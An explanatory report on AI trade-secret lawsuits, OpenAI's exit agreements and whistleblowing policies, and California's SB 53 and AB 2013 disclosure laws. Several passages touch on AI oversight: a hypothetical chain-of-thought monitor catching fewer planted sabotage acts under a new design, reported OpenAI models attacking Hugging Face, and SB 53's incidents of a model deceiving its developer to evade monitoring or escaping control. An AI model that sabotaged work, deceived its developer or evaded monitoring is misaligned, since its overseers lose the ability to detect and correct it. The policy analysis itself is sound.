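- Code repositories store every change to a program, with its date and author. They could show a block of xAI's code arriving in one piece, perhaps with its original comments and mistakes.
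- Access logs and messages could show who opened a stolen file, when, and whom they told.
- Experiment records list the settings and results of each training run, including the failures.

The experiment records might be the most useful, because they could also clear the defendant. Suppose xAI accused a competitor of copying an unusual learning-rate schedule. If the records showed 40 small runs over three months, gradually approaching that schedule, the competitor would have good evidence that it had developed the schedule independently, which is lawful. If the schedule appeared in the first run, a week after an engineer arrived from xAI, a court could reasonably suspect copying.

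They would be little use against an engineer who merely remembers a failed experiment, because they would show only that nobody at her new company tried it.

xAI never got this far. A plaintiff has to state a plausible claim before it can demand a competitor's records, and much of what would make the claim plausible is in those records. The rule protects companies from rivals who sue in order to look through their files. It also means that a developer could use a stolen training method without anyone outside being able to show it.

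### Apple's complaint

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026, less than four weeks after Lin's second ruling. Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, had spent 24 years at Apple, most recently as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, had joined OpenAI in January after eight years at Apple. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, the secrets concern devices and how to make them, not AI models.

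| | xAI's last complaint | Apple's first complaint |
|---|---|---|
| How the secrets reached OpenAI | Li revealed them in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him | Liu downloaded files from Apple's network while working for OpenAI, and Tan asked candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews |
| What OpenAI knew | Li's slide carried the word "confidential" | Tan had an internal Apple document on its checks for departing staff, and he and colleagues sent it to recruits |
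| What OpenAI did with them | Listened | Had a supplier use Apple's metal-finishing technique by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed |

Apple's allegations are unproven, but each supplies something that Lin had found missing from xAI's case. Liu allegedly kept an Apple laptop and found a flaw that still let him into the company's storage. He reportedly wrote to a colleague still at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny." Asking a candidate for "actual parts" is also very different from asking what she worked on. One candidate reportedly said he hadn't known staff could take such things out of the office.

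Use is also easier to prove here, because an expert can examine a metal finish and the supplier's staff can testify about who asked for it.

OpenAI asked the court in August to dismiss the case, arguing that Tan had followed normal recruiting practice and that Liu had been trying to help a former colleague, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI may also be able to cite a case that Apple won. In Hooked Media v. Apple (2020), a California appeals court held that an employer does not misappropriate secrets merely by hiring people who remember a competitor's confidential information, because a ban on such hiring would amount to a non-compete. But that decision doesn't help someone who downloads files after leaving the company.

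### The evidence Apple has obtained

On 13 October 2026 Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence early, partly because he saw a real danger that someone might destroy it. The order covers forensic copies of devices, OpenAI's guides for interviewing Apple's staff, presentations summarizing those interviews, and Liu's chats with an Apple colleague, according to the Italian report *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). Davila refused early access to OpenAI's research files on metal finishes, power management and batteries. Apple can soon learn how information may have reached OpenAI, but must wait for ordinary discovery to see what OpenAI's engineers did with it.

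About two weeks later, the judge allowed Apple to examine Liu's activity since 23 January on ChatGPT, Claude and two AI agents, Codex and OpenClaw, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l'esame di un Mac mini*. An engineer who works through AI tools leaves a dated record of what he asked and which files he supplied. Such records could help close the evidence gap in cases about training methods, where an engineer's thoughts previously were not recorded.

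At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to copy the devices of 14 employees, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using Apple's information. That overstates what happened at the hearing, though Davila can enforce the agreement.

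### Saying what the secret is

Apple had less success defining what it wanted. It asked for evidence about "Apple Originated Information", which Davila found amorphous, and he gave Apple five days to propose something narrower. The two sides later agreed on terms, and some of the searches went ahead.

Vagueness about the alleged secrets can even end a case. Early in 2026 AlphaSense, a financial research company, accused two employees of taking secrets about an AI tool. According to Foley Hoag, a New York court refused to grant the company a restraining order. At a further hearing, the defendant argued that AlphaSense had not specified its secrets, and AlphaSense later dropped the case.

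Rebecca Trinidad, who sued OpenAI without a lawyer, also described her secrets vaguely. She claimed to own frameworks for "emergent identity" and "autonomous multi-agent collaboration". These names do not explain what the methods are, so it is hard to see how anyone could have searched OpenAI's code for them. The court dismissed her claim in January 2026 on a different ground, that she had shared the frameworks with ChatGPT and had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep them secret. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls this the first decision to deal directly with whether sharing a secret with a generative AI service ends its protection.

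The answer may differ for business customers, since many business versions of these services promise confidentiality. It may also differ if an engineer breaks her employer's rules by pasting its code into a competitor's chatbot, because the employer can argue that it took reasonable measures to keep the code secret and she ignored them.

### OpenAI's countersuit and the trial

*Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* (Mekelburg) reports that on 30 November 2026 Apple asked to add a list of at least 481 trade secrets to its complaint. Apple now also alleges that Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work email account to a personal computer, and obscured confidentiality markings on documents. A list identifies the secrets better than "Apple Originated Information" does, but 481 items would be a lot for a jury, more than four times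 as many as in Ding's case. Apple may have to choose its best examples before the trial, which is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had filed its own claims. It alleges that an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, then presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence of this. If OpenAI is right about the presentation, it will face the same question xAI lost on, which is whether the executives asked for the information or merely listened.

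OpenAI is also challenging the confidentiality agreement that Apple's employees must sign. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI argues the agreement covers essentially everything non-public that employees learn at work, and so restricts their use of ordinary professional skills and exposes them to lawsuits. Much the same objection applies to the agreement that xAI's engineers sign. If OpenAI wins this argument, employees of AI companies could use it against their own contracts, including any at OpenAI with similar terms.

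## OpenAI's exit agreements and its policy on raising concerns

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that banned them from criticizing the company as well as disclosing its secrets. This caused a scandal, and OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism within a week. It now publishes a policy that encourages staff to report safety concerns, but it still forbids them to reveal trade secrets. In October 2026, it fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

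### What departing employees had to sign

The exit agreement banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox's first report, as quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned by working there long enough. OpenAI's staff often received most of their pay as equity, and a vested stake could be worth millions of dollars.

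A few days later Vox (2024) published the documents. The separation letter gave people 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted when employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. When one man declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be shut out of future sales. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff could sell only when the company arranged a sale. Being shut out would leave his equity worth little to him, which made the new threat nearly as serious as the old one.

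The exit agreements were legally doubtful because OpenAI offered departing employees only equity they had already earned in return for signing. OpenAI could have argued that the equity was never fully theirs, because the incorporation documents of the company that held it allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's stake to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI abandoned the terms before a court had to decide.

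Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, although he had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, but he had signed a separation letter that stated it plainly. Both men may have signed without reading closely, but OpenAI representatives had been quoting the provision to departing employees that spring.

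### OpenAI's reversal

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, NBC Los Angeles reported. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already agreed to the ban.

The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as covering a majority of past employees. People who leave after a serious dispute often negotiate mutual promises, so those still bound may include some of the people with the most to tell.

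OpenAI was also vague about whether it would let critics sell their equity. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That covers people who join a competitor, but it does not rule out barring someone from selling because they refused to sign a document.

### What a ban on criticism protects

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects information, a non-disparagement clause protects a reputation. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". This is the kind of criticism a non-disparagement clause forbids, although it contains nothing a competitor could use to build a system. An engineer who praised OpenAI's network design and described it layer by layer would reveal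 architecture information without criticizing the company.

Dropping the clause therefore did not weaken OpenAI's protection for its technical secrets. A former employee can now publicly call the company careless, as long as she doesn't reveal confidential facts to support the claim. This limits how persuasive she can be, since outsiders have only her word.

Keeping the agreement itself secret did further harm, because outsiders could not take it into account when interpreting former employees' silence. If 20 safety researchers leave a company and none of them complains, an outsider might be mildly reassured, but their silence means much less if they stand to lose millions of dollars by complaining.

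### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable while governments do not oversee them effectively. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about broke no law. They asked companies to commit to four things:

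1. No agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

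This demand is narrower than a general right to publish architecture. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, staff should use it first. Until such a process existed, they wanted staff to keep the freedom to raise concerns publicly.

Their last request depends on who decides that the other processes have failed. An engineer who loses an argument about a launch may believe that the company ignored her, while her managers believe they listened and disagreed. An independent organization could help by examining the confidential facts, without publishing them, and forming its own view. However, the federal immunity for reports to officials and lawyers does not cover reports to such an organization.

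OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), a New York Times report carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. OpenAI did not commit to the four requests in its answer, and Google declined to comment. A month later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and wrote that it was removing them.

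InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports another threat, raised by Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter. OpenAI's sign-on agreements had historically put vested equity at risk if the company fired someone for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. An employee who leaked evidence of a danger could lose equity she had already earned as well as her job, even if she never signed an exit agreement.

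### The complaint to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the sale of shares and other investments in the United States. On 1 July 2024 lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, and asked him to investigate the company's agreements. They had already filed a formal complaint with copies attached.

They relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The lawyers alleged four breaches:

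- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created to encourage people to report.

The demand for consent is perhaps the most serious, since an employee would have to warn the company before reporting it. A secret agreement also makes enforcement harder, because an employee who shows it to a regulator breaches it.

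The SEC can punish a company for such terms without proof that they kept anyone silent, as the trade publication Legal Dive explains. Earlier penalties varied widely.

| Company | Year | Restriction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Staff in internal investigations needed the legal department's permission to discuss them | $130,000 |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | Staff could not give confidential information to third parties, with no exception for the SEC | $10 million |
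| Monolith Resources | 2023 | Departing staff gave up whistleblower rewards | $225,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Clients had to keep the terms of settlements confidential | $18 million |

Even the largest of these would have been a small sum for OpenAI, which was then worth about $80 billion. A more useful remedy would have been to make OpenAI tell everyone who had signed that they were free to report, as KBR had to do. KBR also paid a penalty even though it had agreed to correct its wording, so OpenAI's reforms in May would not necessarily have protected it from one.

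OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The reply did not address the alleged clauses on consent and rewards. On 1 August, Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had granted it, and about any SEC investigations. The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint, and no finding or penalty against OpenAI over these agreements has become public.

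Rule 21F-17 would be of limited use to most safety researchers because it protects reports of securities violations. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous would need to connect the danger to such a violation, for example a false statement to investors. Whistleblower Network News reported that the whistleblowers' law firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The firm probably did so because that law requires employers to tell staff about the federal immunity.

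### The policy of January 2026

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. On 12 January 2026 it replaced that policy with a much longer one, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

The policy covers employees, interns, agents, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI, which should include freelance testers. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for European Union countries where OpenAI has at least 50 staff.

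An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. A concern can qualify even if the company hasn't broken a law or one of its own rules. Examples include gaps in testing before a launch and weaknesses in monitoring. Good faith requires a reasonable belief that the concern needs further attention, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

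OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct such as fraud. A report of misconduct can lead to a formal investigation, with interviews and a finding. For a safety concern, the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the company has already made a business decision with the right people involved. The team could therefore close its review of an engineer's concern even if she is right about the danger, because her managers knew about it and went ahead.

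OpenAI tells staff they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", such as the SEC, Congress or California's attorney general, without telling the company first. It promises not to retaliate against them if they act in good faith. This reverses the consent requirement that the whistleblowers described in 2024.

The main text gives no similar freedom to tell journalists or independent researchers, and it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Only the EU appendix states that the law may protect public disclosure, in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

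OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets when it published the policy. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except through legally protected disclosures, and OpenAI gave national security as the reason. National security is a good reason to protect weights and detailed training recipes. But the policy's ban on leaks covers all confidential information, including a failed safety test that would be no use to a foreign government.

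The earlier version, from OpenAI (2024), gave safety concerns much less room.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 pages | 13 pages |
| Safety matters covered | Violations of law, regulation or company policy | Any good-faith concern about a risk of harm |
| Disagreement with a launch | Goes to the team responsible for the launch | Compliance can take it to senior leaders or a board committee |
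| Reports to authorities | OpenAI "does not prohibit" them | Staff need not tell OpenAI first, and Congress is on the list |
| Timetable | None | For misconduct, a reply within 2 business days and an update within 30 days |
| Anonymous reports | Staff must not try to identify the person | OpenAI cannot see identifying metadata, but the ban on trying to identify the person is gone |

### How the policy compares with others

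The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique of the first version of the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the critique.

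AIWI's main remaining objection is that employees may not be able to enforce the promise against retaliation. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, and an internal policy does not change that unless it is legally binding. AIWI also found no appeal for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, no direct route to the board's safety committee, and no regular figures on how the system performs. It considers the new timetable an important improvement, although OpenAI promises it only for misconduct and sets no deadline for safety concerns.

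OpenAI has largely met the first of the four requests in the "Right to Warn" letter, which concerns non-disparagement. Its anonymous reporting line partly meets the second, for an anonymous way to raise concerns, but reports go to OpenAI's own Compliance team and not to an independent organization. OpenAI allows staff to report to regulators, but has not accepted that they may share confidential information with the public as a last resort.

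Other developers had published less by January 2026. Anthropic's policy covered failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. It would help an employee less than OpenAI's broad definition if the danger they were worried about fell outside those rules. AIWI found no published policies from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Their internal rules may be better than OpenAI's, but outsiders, including job applicants, can't check or compare them.

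### An engineer with a concern about monitoring

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tests a new design that runs each token through the same layers more times. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought caught 85 of 100 planted acts of sabotage with the old design and 62 with the new one. The company plans to use the new design in its next model, and she thinks this is a mistake.

| Whom she tells | OpenAI's policy | US law |
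|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protects her | Little protection for a purely internal report, outside some state laws |
| A US regulator | Protects her, with no notice to OpenAI | Immunity for the trade secret, if she suspects a violation of law |
| Her own lawyer | Does not mention this | The same immunity, on the same condition |
| An independent researcher | Treats an unauthorized disclosure as misconduct | No immunity |
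| A journalist | Treats it as misconduct | No immunity |

Telling her manager is the simplest choice, because no secret leaves the company. Her concern fits the policy's example of weaknesses in monitoring. But AIWI points to Digital Realty v. Somers, in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only inside their company. An internal report may also achieve nothing. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the executives answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

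OpenAI's policy covers more reports to regulators than the federal trade-secret immunity does, because the immunity requires a suspected violation of law. A design that makes a model harder to monitor is not illegal in itself, so an employee worried about one may have no violation to report. California's newer rules cover some grave dangers that break no law, but only for certain employees. OpenAI's policy lets employees report any good-faith concern, and the company would find it awkward to sue someone for a report it had said they were always free to make.

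A lawyer can tell the employee whether there is a possible violation before she decides anything else. She needs her own lawyer because OpenAI's lawyers represent the company. She can often describe the problem without revealing the design, by saying that a planned change makes sabotage harder to detect.

The outside researcher might be the best person to judge her experiment, but is also one of the most dangerous people for her to tell. The two figures are confidential even if she says nothing about layers. She could discuss published looped models, such as ByteDance's Ouro, and ask how to test their effect on monitoring. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

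The engineer takes the greatest risk when she talks to a journalist, because the legal protection for a newspaper that publishes a leak does not extend to its source. She can give her opinion that OpenAI takes monitoring too lightly, but she would need the figures to prove it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story for *The Information*, wrote that the company had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information.

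Aschenbrenner later gave his account in an interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes. He had written a memo criticizing OpenAI's security and shared it with members of the board. Managers were unhappy, and human resources gave him an official warning. Several months later OpenAI fired him over a different document, a set of ideas on preparedness, safety and security that he had sent to outside researchers for comment. He said that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI at the time. He recalled that when he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which would not have enabled a competitor to build a model.

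He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. No public document shows who is right.

He sent the memo to the company's own directors and the other document to people outside, who are in the same position as the independent researcher in the engineer's case. If his account is correct, the outside disclosure gave OpenAI a reason to discipline him and the memo made the punishment worse. The 2026 policy's definition of retaliation includes any adverse action taken because someone raised a concern in good faith, so punishing him more harshly for the memo would probably count. He would still have trouble proving it unless the company had put its reasons in writing.

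### The three researchers fired in October 2026

A more recent dispute is even closer to the engineer's. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI and had warned colleagues about designs that could make models harder to understand or control. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI looked for the source of the leak after the September report that Astra used recurrent depth. The company suspected the three of giving details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had called recurrent depth possibly the worst development for AI safety so far.

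Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October. They deny sharing its confidential information with outsiders.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for privacy. They also remove the record that could have cleared the researchers. OpenAI's policy lists using non-approved communication channels as misconduct, so using disappearing messages might have breached the policy even if they contained no secrets.

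Each of the three gives a different account of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He says the company fired him for how he communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
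- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.
- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It has not published details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a real leak or used its confidentiality rules to remove critics. OpenAI had tolerated some criticism. The blogger thezvi records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that, before losing his job, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of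 what OpenAI does" and glad he was allowed to write it.

The policy on raising concerns would not have settled the matter, because its promise about outside reports does not cover METR or Greenblatt, who are not authorities. Korbak had permission to talk to METR, but the policy does not define the limits of such permission. In their parting letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

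Constantin reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to state what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

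## California's disclosure laws: what may be redacted and what staff may report

OpenAI wrote its own policy on raising concerns and can change it, but two California laws that took effect at the start of 2026 bind both OpenAI and its competitors. SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These developers may redact trade secrets, but they may not silence the employees who work on those risks. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and gives them no right to redact it. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the state is taking its property.

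### What SB 53 makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous year, including that of companies under common control, was more than $500 million.

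The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

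| Document | Who produces it | Main contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | How the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights | The public |
| Transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The public |
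| Additions to that report | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, and how far outside evaluators took part | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Assessments of models that the company uses itself | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days | All frontier developers | What happened and why it qualifies | The Office of Emergency Services |

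A developer can comply with these requirements without revealing a model's network design, parameter count or training recipe. The only architectural fact that compliance reveals is that the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

California's public-records law does not apply to the last two documents. From 2027 the state will publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, but it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

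The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Violations include making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the company's own framework. A company may choose what to commit to in its framework, but the law then requires it to meet those commitments.

### What a developer may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction in the published version and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

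Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model unless its monitor catches at least 80 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, and then explains how engineers plant them. A rival could copy the planting method, so the company might redact that explanation and note that it describes a secret way of building test cases. The company would have trouble justifying redacting the number 80, because knowing it would not help anyone build a model.

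A company cannot redact information, such as an embarrassing test result, merely because it is confidential. The company would have to show that the information is a trade secret or that another ground for redaction applies.

The law's weakness is that nobody routinely checks the redactions. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Hattingh (2025) examined SB 53 and similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois shortly before SB 53 became law. He expected companies to redact anything that arguably qualified as a trade secret, because the definition is so broad. SB 53 was the only one of the four bills that did not let the attorney general request the unredacted version. The final law doesn't either, so the attorney general would probably have to use general investigative powers or go to court.

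Even an honest redaction can remove important information. Hattingh imagines a new, very efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

He proposed two changes. The first would bar companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The second would let the attorney general challenge a redaction after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already make firms justify their trade-secret claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge. California adopted neither change. The second would be fairly easy to add, since it only tests whether a claimed secret is real. The first would force companies to publish real secrets, which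 invites the kind of constitutional challenge that xAI has brought against AB 2013. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes SB 53's redaction right as a safety valve that reduces the risk of such a challenge.

Martinez (2025) raises a problem with suppliers' proprietary information, which developers often hold under NDAs and use to build and evaluate models. The right to redact covers only published documents, so a report to the Office of Emergency Services might have to include this information. A legal duty to report normally overrides a private promise of secrecy, but the supplier might still sue. For published documents, the trade-secret ground for redaction mentions only the developer's own secrets, so a developer would probably have to argue that publishing a supplier's secret would itself break trade-secret law.

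### What Anthropic's redactions hide

Anthropic's first Risk Report is about 100 pages long and assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose. One entry in its table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]" and falls between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Judging by its position, the redacted appendix may concern security, but that is a guess.

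Under SB 53, a bare label like this would be enough only if naming the subject would itself cause harm. However, the duty to explain redactions may not apply here, because it covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote the report under its own Responsible Scaling Policy and has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. If a company puts its most informative material in a voluntary report, it can redact that report without giving reasons, provided that what remains is not materially misleading.

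In another case, Anthropic redacted an entire incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had its model Claude review a risk assessment and published the review. Claude rated the redacted incident among the most informative about whether the models were aligned. It wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

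If a vaguer account would have protected whatever needed protecting, removing the whole incident was not "necessary" in SB 53's sense. Ordinary readers could not have made that argument because they did not know what was missing. They only learned that the incident mattered because a reviewer had seen it and the company chose to publish the reviewer's complaint. The reviewer was the company's own product, a conflict of interest stated at the start of the review.

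A developer can avoid redactions by writing in general terms, since SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. General wording, unlike a visible redaction, doesn't show readers that something is missing. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites the company's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of 30 December 2025 as its disclosure under AB 2013 and describes it as high-level and limited.

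### Which employees may report, and to whom

SB 53 also added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code. Section 1107 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
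- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under Section 1107.1, a covered employee may report if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The first ground, unlike the federal trade-secret immunity and most whistleblower statutes, does not require anyone to have broken a law.

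A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, independent researchers and evaluators such as METR. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 worked on safety and may well have been covered employees, but this section of the law would not have protected conversations with METR or Ryan Greenblatt.

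A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents these reports, and may not retaliate against an employee who makes one. In 2024, OpenAI allegedly required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Applying that requirement to such a report would now be illegal. xAI also could not enforce its ban on disclosure without an officer's permission to prevent one. Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through workplace notices or in writing every year.

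The employee can also enforce the law herself, whereas a company's internal policy may not be binding. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. It can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that relief.

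Large developers must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The standard here is lower, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information indicates a danger or violation. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and response, and must share reports and responses quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for safety concerns, so the monthly update is a gain for the employees who qualify.

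The hypothetical engineer at OpenAI whose test showed that a new design made sabotage harder to detect probably qualifies if her job is to test monitors, but probably not if she designs networks and ran the test out of curiosity.

She would also struggle to use the danger ground, because she would have to connect a weaker monitor to an incident that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The violation ground would be easier if the company had promised in its framework a level of monitoring that the new design does not meet. She would then be reporting a suspected violation of law, so the federal immunity would also protect her if she gave the attorney general details of the design in confidence.

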